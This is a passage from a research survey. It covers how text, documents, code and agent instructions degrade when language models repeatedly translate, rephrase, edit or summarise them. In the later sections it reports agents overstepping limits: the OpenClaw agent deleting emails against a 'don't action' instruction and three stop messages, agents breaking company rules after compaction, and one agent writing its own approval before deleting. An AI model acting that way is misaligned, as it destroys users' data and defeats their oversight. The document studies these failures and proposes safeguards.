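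Low temperature helps because it makes the round trip repeatable. If a text comes back from French unchanged once, it will come back unchanged every time. Some sentences are nearly this stable at higher temperatures. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translate single sentences into French and back at a temperature of 0.7. One sentence began "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter". The first round trip put it into the past tense and dropped "through". In the versions that followed, the English varied only between a "mix" and a "mixture" of emotions.

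So a low temperature can stop further losses, but it doesn't undo the first ones, and a mistranslation can be just as stable as a correct sentence. French was one of the easiest bridge languages, so the test doesn't show whether a low temperature would have kept the mention of the lorry driver in the Thai chain.

The team also compared three instructions on 30 news articles, again with Llama. The simplest just asked for a translation. The standard one, used in all the other translation chains, called the model a translation expert and asked it to preserve the full meaning. The strictest added that the model must not add, omit or modify any details and should keep the tone and style. Stricter instructions preserved more of the facts and wording. However, the lorry story was badly distorted even under the standard instruction. Instructions can limit how freely a model translates, but they can't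 make up for gaps in its Thai. The team calls distortion unavoidable, which fits most of its chains but is too strong for the French ones at the lowest temperature, where the losses practically stopped after two rounds.

### Repeated rephrasing

To take translation out of the experiment, the team had models rephrase 30 news articles in English 100 times each, with an instruction to keep the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Facts were lost more steadily, with no clear levelling off by the end. Llama alone did best, Llama and Mistral together did worse, and the chain that also included Gemma did worst. Gemma had slowed the losses in translation, so its size can't fully explain its effect on a mixed chain. Perhaps each model rewords the text towards its own usual phrasing, so a mixed chain keeps changing the wording.

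Rephrasing can also make a text longer. When Geng and colleagues had Llama rephrase "We begin with a prologue" 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, the five words grew to 36. In the last version, the prologue provides background information, establishes the setting and lays "a solid foundation" for the events that follow. None of this was in the original, but a model is likely to produce it when writing about a prologue.

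Other chains go back and forth between two versions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times and found that each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. With GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster became a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority, then a "protection" against a majority "overpowering" it, and then a "safeguard" again. To measure the pattern, they compared each version Tᵢ with Tᵢ₋₂:

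periodicity = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

The distance d is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of their length. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and the largest Llama 3 model tested scored 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove a cycle. The better evidence is that neighbouring versions differed more than versions two steps apart.

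Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and A is already phrased the way the model tends to write. When they also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the outputs moved to a cycle of three. The cycle of two persisted when they switched between four instructions or four models. Raising the temperature weakened the cycle, but raising it further produced nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each step only lowered the periodicity from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

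They also tried translation back and forth, which scored 0.87. This score measures how closely a text resembles its previous version in the same language, so it isn't comparable to the results from *Broken Telephone*, which look much worse. A text can stay close to its previous version at every step and still drift a long way from the original.

Fifteen rounds are also too few to show that a chain has settled for good. Geng and colleagues extended their rephrasing chains to 500 rounds with GPT-4o-mini, and 66% to 76% of the chains, depending on the collection, still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three forms or fewer. At ordinary temperatures, many chains return to the same phrasings without being confined to them.

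### What newer models do

The *Broken Telephone* scores describe small models from 2024, and translation has improved greatly since. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back. A judging model deducted points for errors, and a text passed if it scored 80 or more. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 97% of the texts passed on chains of widely used languages. On the chain of Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, at least 93% passed, so Thai is no longer the obstacle it was for Llama and Mistral. But an error that changes the meaning loses a text only five points, so a text can pass with a few of them.

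Less common languages are still difficult. Gemini's pass rate fell to 59% on two chains that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, and the next best model passed 32% of the time. Burkert and colleagues found a similar gap across 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. They scored how much meaning survived a single round trip on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder sentences, French averaged 0.87 and Fijian 0.29. The average for the ten languages with the least training data rose from 0.33 among the earliest models to 0.51 among the latest, and the best recent models reached about 0.74.

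The kind of error has changed as well. When Burkert and colleagues looked for sentences that would still trip up strong models, those with numbers, dates and idioms came back almost intact. The most reliable way to cause an error was to mention two people of the same gender and let only the context show which of them did what. The translations usually preserved the events, but often not who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" can come back as "the concerns were dismissed". The bus that changed from the cause of the accident to its victim is a more severe case of the same error. Sentences that depend on hedging, irony or attribution belong to the same group, which averaged 0.63 across all models, compared with 0.79 for simple control sentences.

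Both benchmarks translate each text out of English and back only once. If every round trip had an independent 3% chance of spoiling a text, as Gemini's pass rate might suggest, only about 5% of texts would survive 100 trips. That is probably too pessimistic, because most of the losses in the low-temperature chains came in the first two rounds. A strong model might well keep the lorry driver's story intact for 100 rounds in French or Thai. Rerunning the original experiment with one of these models would test this directly.

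### Translated pages on Wikipedia

Outside the laboratory, a text rarely makes 100 round trips, but a single bad translation can reach many readers and enter later prompts through search. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* (2026) documents such a case at the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models and has published more than 1,500 articles. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences without any source. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose sources were about something else. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page for the family's origins that doesn't mention the family.

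These errors are harder to catch than an absurd one like an exploding bus, because the sentences are plausible and the citations make them look checked. 404 Media doesn't identify any reader or model that relied on them, so the case shows how false text gets onto a public page but not what effect it had afterwards.

The share of such text varies widely between editions. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of articles. MIT Technology Review (2025) audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. The magazine worries mainly about training, because Wikipedia can be the largest online source for a small language and future models may learn from the mistakes. A search tool can put a faulty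 page into a prompt as soon as the page is online.

Wikipedia's editors allowed the association's translations to continue, but decided that a translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked after another such error. Editors may then delete that translator's work. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's president, told 404 Media that errors do occur and that translators must now also have a second model compare each draft with the source text, which he described as an addition to human review. This comparison can catch an invented sentence because the translator still has the original article. A model that later retrieves only the finished page cannot make the comparison, and detecting a wrong citation requires opening the cited book, as Lebleu did.

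## A work document edited twenty times in separate sessions

A work document can return to a model many times, with a different request each time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated this with 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python programs. A model edited each document twenty times, each time in a separate session. Each session contained the current version of the document, one instruction and some irrelevant files, but none of the earlier conversation, as when a user pastes a draft into a new chat. If the model introduced an error in one session, the error was part of the document it received in the next.

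### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

One of the documents is a ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one session, the model has to split the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. In the next, it receives those files and has to merge them into a single ledger in order of date. If it does both correctly, the final ledger has the same content as the original. The researchers can therefore score the result by comparing two ledgers, and nobody has to work out in advance what the category files should contain. In symbols:

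t = M(s, x→), ŝ = M(t, x←), score = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original ledger, M is the model, x→ is the instruction to split, t is the set of category files, x← is the instruction to merge, and ŝ is the restored ledger. sim is 1 if the two ledgers have the same content and lower if they differ. The next round trip starts from ŝ, but the score always compares the result with s, so it reflects all the damage so far.

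Other pairs of edits convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back, or rewrite it in the format of Beancount, an accounting program. Some ordinary edits, such as reordering a report's sections, destroy information, so the model is also told to record the original order in a separate file. The full test covers 310 real documents that the team found online, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Most have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs repeat during the ten round trips.

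A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, the team had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 edits, and it classified 94% of them as real attempts. About one edit in six was only a partial attempt. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### A separate score for each kind of document

A score that counts matching characters would penalize changing 200 g of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kg, which leaves the recipe the same, more than changing it to 800 g, which ruins it. For each of the 52 domains, the team therefore wrote a parser, a program that converts the document into structured data, such as a list of ingredients with quantities and units. A second function compares the data. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. The team also tested each score by deleting K of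 a document's N parts, which had to lower the score to 1 − K/N or less.

They then compared these scores with general measures on almost 10,000 restored documents. The best was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores. Among documents that stayed within 20% of their original length, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the judge's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Measures that count shared characters or words gave low scores to harmless rewording. Judging models, and measures that compare overall meaning, gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

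This comparison assumes the parsers' scores are correct, so it can't test whether they are. Laban and colleagues provide some separate evidence. They inspected low-scoring documents by hand and found real losses, and they corrected parsers that had rejected good output. They accept that the parsers probably still miss some errors.

### Scores after twenty edits

The team tested 19 models, which lost an average of 50 points out of 100 over the twenty edits. The three best lost about 25. The table gives the scores of six models. Its last column shows the final score each would have had if every round trip had removed the same share as the first.

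| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0.0 |

Each domain weights the parts of a document differently, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. The team considers a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after twenty edits. Python was the only domain where most models reached this score, with 17 of 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 domains. The document lost at least 20 points in about 80% of the combinations of model and domain.

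Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 scored almost the same after the first round trip but finished 16 points apart, so a short test can be a poor guide to how a model handles a long series of edits. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97.3 and everyday documents 89.9. The model preserved repetitive, highly structured files best and did worse with ordinary prose. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting the ledger, tended to be harder than local ones, but the correlation was only 0.08.

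### A few large errors

The average score falls smoothly, but individual documents lose most of their points in large drops. Laban and colleagues found that round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the documents had at least one such drop within twenty edits. These drops lowered the average score across all documents by 19.2 points, or about 50 points for each affected document. All the smaller errors together lowered the average by 3 points. The figures for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 are similar, except that half or slightly more of their documents were affected.

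Few of the documents therefore scored close to 80.9. Most came through Gemini's edits nearly intact, while a minority lost about half of their score. This makes spot checks less useful, because someone who finds the first few versions correct may stop checking before the failure occurs.

The team also separated missing content from wrong content. Suppose a ledger has 100 entries, 95 come back and the score is 80. The missing entries account for 5 of the 20 lost points, and errors in the remaining entries account for the other 15. For the weakest models, such as GPT 4o, missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss. For the two Claude 4.6 models it made up only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. Such errors are harder to notice than a ledger shrunk by half, because a ledger with the right number of entries looks fine even when some amounts are wrong.

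### Why the loss slows down

After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of 96.8. If every round trip preserved the same share, ten of them would give

100 × 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 72.2

The measured score was 80.9. The model lost about 2.8% per round trip over the first five and about 1.4% per round trip over the last five. Every model in the table scored higher than its constant rate of loss would predict.

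Differences between documents could produce this pattern, much as a mixture of fragile and stable details could explain the plateau in the library story. Suppose that three-quarters of the documents never lose anything and the rest lose 12.8% of what remains at every round trip. The average is then 96.8 after one round trip, 87.6 after five and 81.4 after ten, which is close to Gemini's results. The loss slows because the fragile documents have less left to lose. These shares are invented, and real failures are more sudden, but the large differences between domains make some such mixture likely.

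Repetition is another cause, and there is direct evidence for it. The team took one document from each of 50 domains and repeated a single pair of edits ten times. GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it worked through different pairs on the same documents. Scores on the two versions of the test were almost equal after the first round trip. A model that has split and merged a ledger once may leave it in a form that it can split and merge again without further damage. The main test repeats some pairs in its later rounds, so part of the slowdown comes from the test's design. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different pairs would have caused more damage, and a real document that never gets the same request twice may also be damaged more.

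The loss continued after twenty edits. When the team extended the test to 100 edits for four OpenAI models, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after twenty edits to 58.7 after 100. It lost about 20 points in the first ten edits and 2 in the last ten.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

The team tested the effect of length by preparing six versions of a document in each of five domains, ranging from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on the shortest versions and 90.1 on the longest. After ten, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. With only five documents of each length, the scores for the lengths in between are uneven, but the gap between shortest and longest clearly widens as the edits continue.

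The irrelevant files had a similar effect. Each session in the main test included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model didn't need. For the ledger, this included the organisation's reimbursement policy. Removing these files raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten. Someone who attaches a whole project folder to every request may see no harm at first.

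### Editing with tools

In the main test, the model had to write out the whole edited document, so it could introduce an error into any line, including lines unrelated to the request. Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four OpenAI models that could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with these tools, even though a program can change one passage and leave the rest alone, and the models could leave irrelevant files unopened. After twenty edits, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without them, and GPT 4.1 scored 40.4 with tools and 49.5 without.

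The result is weak evidence about tools designed for editing. The test offered no command for replacing a single passage. Models could write scripts to do this, but GPT 4.1 used scripts for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%. For the rest, they mostly wrote out whole files again. Most of GPT 5.4's disadvantage with tools also arose in the first round trip, and over the other nine it lost slightly less with tools than without.

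The risk of corrupting a file depends heavily on how the model specifies a change. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared several formats using 640 edits to 224 real Python files. In some formats, the model quotes the code it wants to change or the lines around it. If the quoted text has no match, the edit fails with an error, and none of these edits landed in the wrong place. Other formats use line numbers, and when the file had shifted by a single line, these edits silently corrupted 99.1% of the files.

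Quoting is safe only if the program requires a close match. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested models' patches to configuration files and found that almost none applied under strict matching. A more tolerant program applied 96% of them but put 14% to 20% in the wrong place without reporting an error. The paper proposes instead that the model name only the setting and its new value, and that an ordinary program make the change.

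This works well for changing one value, but splitting a ledger moves nearly every line. The model could still choose a category for each entry and leave the copying to a program. An entry might then end up in the wrong file, but its amount would stay the same.

None of these methods checks whether a change is a good one. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an edit only if the result exactly matches the preview. In 144 trials on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format, it blocked every fault the team deliberately introduced, but it would still save a false statement if the preview had been approved. An AI with permission to change files may also delete them by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports one such case, in which the professor also lost a year of lecture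 notes.

### How realistic the test is

The team chose edits that an auditor or a treasurer might plausibly request, but few people ask a model to split a ledger and then immediately merge it again. The reversal is there mainly to make scoring possible, and it hides where an error arose. If the model splits the ledger correctly but merges it badly, the score falls, even though a user who wanted only the category files would have been satisfied. A high score doesn't prove that the split was correct either, because a poor split can be easy to undo. Laban and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the score as a measure of how well content survives cycles of editing. The test excludes work that can't be reversed, such as improving the style of a report.

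The paper's title drew much discussion, and the researchers replied in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call the test a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and agree that its simple tools don't represent commercial products built for a particular kind of work, which can add checks between steps, specialised software and human review. The reply also gives a wider range of losses for strong models, 19% to 34%, which matches the five best in the test, and puts the loss for Python at under 1%. It is reasonable not to read the scores as failure rates for real products, but the reply contains no measurements of how much the extra checks help.

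Current models may well score higher, too, since the newest model in the test dates from March 2026 and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that. *DocOps* (2026), a test of document-editing agents from July 2026, includes the later GPT-5.5. Its pass rate fell from 72.5% on the easiest tasks to 23.7% on the hardest, and the study attributes such declines to the difficulty of keeping track of a document over many steps, rather than to single edits. These rates measure completed tasks, so they can't be compared with the scores for preserved content. *DocOps* also found that the software around a model strongly affected its results, which supports the objection about simple tools.

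It is also unclear how often people bring AI-written text back to a model in a new session. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded how people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip. Those who relied on it heavily usually copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. The others did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. But the study counted copying in both directions between the task page and the chatbot and did not follow the text into later sessions, so it gives no rate for the kind of return that Laban and colleagues simulated.

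### Code that a model keeps improving

Programmers often ask a model to improve code that it has already revised. Such code has no original to restore, so researchers check whether it keeps a property it had at the start. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten programs in C and Java that had passed security checks. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, always starting from its previous version. The average number of security flaws per program was 2.1 in the first versions, 4.7 in versions three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

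The abstract gives a different figure, a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five revisions, which is harder to interpret than the averages because the paper doesn't state the baseline. The baseline can't be the original programs, since they had no known flaws and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to make the code better to 67, and requests for better security to 38. One program originally passed users' input to a database separately from its commands, so that users couldn't insert commands of their own. Asked only to improve the code, the model removed this protection in the second revision while simplifying the program. By the tenth revision, the code had several flaws that would let an attacker insert commands.

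The experiment had no human review between revisions and no comparison with programmers making the same changes. Part of the increase in flaws probably comes from the code's growth, because new features create new places for mistakes, and more complex versions tended to have more flaws. But growth can't explain the loss of an existing protection.

A later study with more models, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem on a smaller scale. Of 96 chains of ten revisions with GPT-4o, 43.7% ended with more flaws than they started with. For three other models the team counted only serious flaws, which increased in 10.5% of the chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Because the measures differ, these figures don't show how much better the other models are than GPT-4o.

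This is compatible with the near-perfect Python scores in Laban and colleagues' test, because their instructions specified exactly what the final program should contain, while a request to improve or simplify code leaves the model to decide what is unnecessary. In one chain in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete the function that checked users' input. The scanner detected no problem, because the remaining code matched none of its patterns for known flaws.

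The team tested a rule that rejected any revision in which the scanner found a new serious flaw. Under this rule, no GPT-5-Nano chain ended with more of these flaws than it started with. However, a reviewing model found that less visible security problems had increased in 20.8% of the chains, compared with 12.5% without the rule. The researchers suspect that passing the scan encouraged the model to make bolder changes. The difference could partly be chance, since these percentages represent 20 and 12 chains out of 96.

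A stricter system did better. It lists the functions and checks that protect the program, rejects any revision that removes the most important ones, and tells the model why. With this system, hidden security problems increased in only 2.1% of the chains, but it completed just 77% of the requested revisions.

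## An agent that summarises and stores its own record

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, ending the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, which ran on an open-source personal assistant called OpenClaw, started deleting emails anyway. Yue's screenshots, described by the programmer Simon Willison, show messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm telling the agent to stop while it kept running commands to clear out old email. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Fortune (2026) also covered the episode. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at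 hundreds of emails.

Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a model summarises its record of the work so far and the summary replaces the record. She said the instruction was lost when this happened. The screenshots confirm the commands and the ignored messages, but not what the summary contained, and TechCrunch says Yue "believes" the size of the inbox caused the compaction. Someone else suggested that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find, might have missed some, and hadn't figured that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The loss of the first instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. They may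 have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current task, but that is a guess.

### How compaction works

An agent rereads its own output at every step, because the application sends the whole conversation each time. In a worked example from Anthropic, an agent classifies each support ticket, searches for relevant articles, sets a priority, chooses a team and drafts a reply. All of this stays in the conversation when the next ticket arrives. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 150,000 tokens after 75 steps. By then the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 75), or 5.7 million tokens, counting repeats.

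According to Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction*, the model writes a summary of the conversation when the server receives a request longer than a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens by default. The server puts the summary in a "compaction block", and the model continues from there. The application adds the block to the conversation as part of an assistant message, and on later requests the server drops everything before the block. A user instruction that survives in the summary is therefore no longer labelled as coming from the user.

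The default prompt instructs the model to write a summary that lets it continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and anything else helpful. That could cover an instruction to wait, but the prompt doesn't mention limits the user has set. An older Anthropic prompt, now deprecated, did list user preferences and promises made to the user. Developers can write their own prompt, or pause after the summary and put important instructions back in.

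AWS's *Compaction* lists a second, newer mechanism for Claude, dated September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, it can keep recent turns word for word, but that wouldn't protect an instruction given at the start of a long session. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers can also delete old tool results without summarising anything. In Yue's case this would have removed the text of old emails and left the instruction in place. OpenAI encrypts its compacted record, which is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so users can't check whether their instructions are still in it.

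### Whether instructions survive

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, restaged the incident with an inbox of 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent had to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. When its record passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it, and a scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar. The team produced 20 summaries and ran five sessions from each. The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

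The summaries kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These results suggest that Yue's explanation is plausible, though they can't show what happened in Yue's own inbox. The comparison with the period before compaction is less convincing, because the agent was still reading the inbox then and had less reason to delete anything. Continuing the same sessions with the full record would have been a better control. The overall deletion rate of 30% is also a rough estimate, because there were only 20 different summaries.

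Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one failure, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summary may have caused some of these failures by changing the task as well as dropping the limit. In a session printed by Wang and colleagues, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

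The team also inserted 15 different instructions, such as using metric units or never sending messages on the user's behalf, at the start of other records, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. The summaries were only a few hundred tokens long, and hardly longer for a record of 100,000 tokens than for one of 10,000. With one of the better setups, an instruction survived 36% of the time at the start of a long record, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Calling the instruction an important constraint helped somewhat.

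Some of these losses may be reasonable. One set of records joined about 128 separate chats, and a summariser could fairly treat a preference from the first chat as out of date, although the inserted text said it applied for the rest of the session. The team therefore also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. But when the researchers gave a model the summary and a choice between two actions, it still picked the one that respected the constraint 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% when they put the constraint back. The damage was smaller than the share of lost constraints suggests, probably because a model does many of the things programmers ask for without being told.

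Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested rules that a company might set, such as never emailing anyone outside it. The agent received a rule, did some ordinary work, and then got a request that the rule forbade. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule while the full record was in the context window. After compaction, 30% of sessions ended in a violation. When the agent had never received the rule, 47% did. In a closer check of 81 compacted sessions, none of the 18 whose summaries kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the other 63.

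Compaction increased violations most for rules that the model had not already learned in training. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for common safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. It had no effect on rules in the system message, because the software does not summarise that message.

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of sessions with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each of these figures comes from only 15 sessions, but the differences are large. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to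 28%. The main test used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate may be too high for systems that allow longer summaries.

Both papers propose keeping the rules out of the summary. Chen's software restores their exact text after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens, and no agent in the main test broke a rule when using it. However, someone has to identify the rules in advance. Wang and colleagues instead had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list kept more than 90% of the inserted instructions, and the rate at which models followed them rose from about 54%, close to guessing between two options, to between 93% and 96%. Preserving an instruction may not always be enough, since the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was in its context.

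### Notes that shrink to a few lines

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and the model rewrites the notes in full at each update. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tracked such notes on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated email, file and other apps. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

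This case shows that a record can survive dozens of rewrites and then lose nearly everything in one, much like the ledgers that came through several edits intact before a large error. A single case can't establish how often such collapses happen.

Zhang and colleagues address this by storing the notes as separate items. Each item contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifying number and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, the model looks for lessons in what happened and writes a few new items. An ordinary program adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates, so the model never has to reproduce the old notes. These small updates account for most of the method's gain on AppWorld's normal tasks, where the agent's average score was 53.3 without notes, 56.9 with the method but without the updates, and 70.3 with both.

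### Old mistakes that stay in view

Keeping the full record has a cost as well, because the agent's mistakes stay in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a very simple task. The model received a list of words, each with a number. Every turn then gave it one of the words, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. If a model got each step right with the same probability p, half of its runs would still be perfect after

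H = ln(1/2) / ln p

steps, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99. In the experiment, however, accuracy fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the model made. An answer was scored as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a single bad total carried forward can't explain the result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models tend to produce whatever is likely to follow the text so far, and that a record full of mistakes is likely to be followed by more mistakes.

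Long records reduced accuracy even when every earlier answer was correct. The largest models almost entirely avoided this loss over 100 turns, but planted errors still affected them. Planted errors had no effect on Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning never referred to those answers. This is encouraging, but a model can ignore its earlier answers in this task because the user's messages still contain every word it needs to recalculate the total. An agent that has deleted the wrong file can't start over this way.

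Telling models to check their earlier answers helped less. It improved the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, so trimming can remove bad examples as well as instructions. It worked here because the latest total contains everything that matters from earlier turns, which is rarely true of real work. The team also reviewed failed runs from three agent tests closer to real work and estimated by hand that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled this pattern. But a repeated mistake may have the same cause each time, rather than each mistake causing the next.

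### Reusing past runs

An agent can also store complete past runs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for what to store, using three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 to 180 example runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

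| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Runs that a judging model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| The same, with unhelpful records deleted later | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

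Storing every run made the first two agents worse than storing nothing new. When a task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, whether or not that output was right. The agent then stored the new run, so a wrong output could mislead it again. The team also gave the driving agent the same examples with their paths corrected. It did better than with the uncorrected paths, and the gap grew over time when it stored every run.

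*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two stages of this process. First, an error in memory affects what the agent does. Then the agent draws a new lesson from the affected run and stores that too, so deleting the original record no longer removes the error.

The table also contains the best evidence for reusing an agent's own output. The hospital agent more than doubled its success rate by storing runs that had passed the strict check. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit on AppWorld, where learning from its own runs raised an agent's average score from 42.4 to 59.5. The agent didn't need correct answers because it got feedback on whether its code had worked. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, which gave no such feedback, the same method lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% without correct answers and raised it to 76.7% with them.

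Rereading its own record can also help an agent stay consistent. In some of the programming records that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent had repeated the user's constraint while it worked. This may be why a method that kept only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the real instructions, though it saved almost none of the inserted ones.

The checks that worked best used evidence from outside the model, such as whether a program ran or whether an answer matched a known correct one. Approval from a judging model was less reliable. It helped the hospital agent a lot, but the driving agent performed worse than it did with its starting examples. Xiong and colleagues use the comparison with correct answers as a stand-in for a human reviewer, but few agents in practical use will have correct answers or a human reviewer for every task.

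Deletion depends on the quality of the check in the same way. The rule in the last row of the table removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average. With the strict check, this rule improved all three agents. When a judging model rated the results instead, the rule reduced the network agent's success rate from 60.67% to 53.08%, partly because misrated runs can lead it to delete good examples. When the rule also took into account how rarely the agent used a record, the hospital agent did slightly better, at 42.88%, with 248 records instead of 784.

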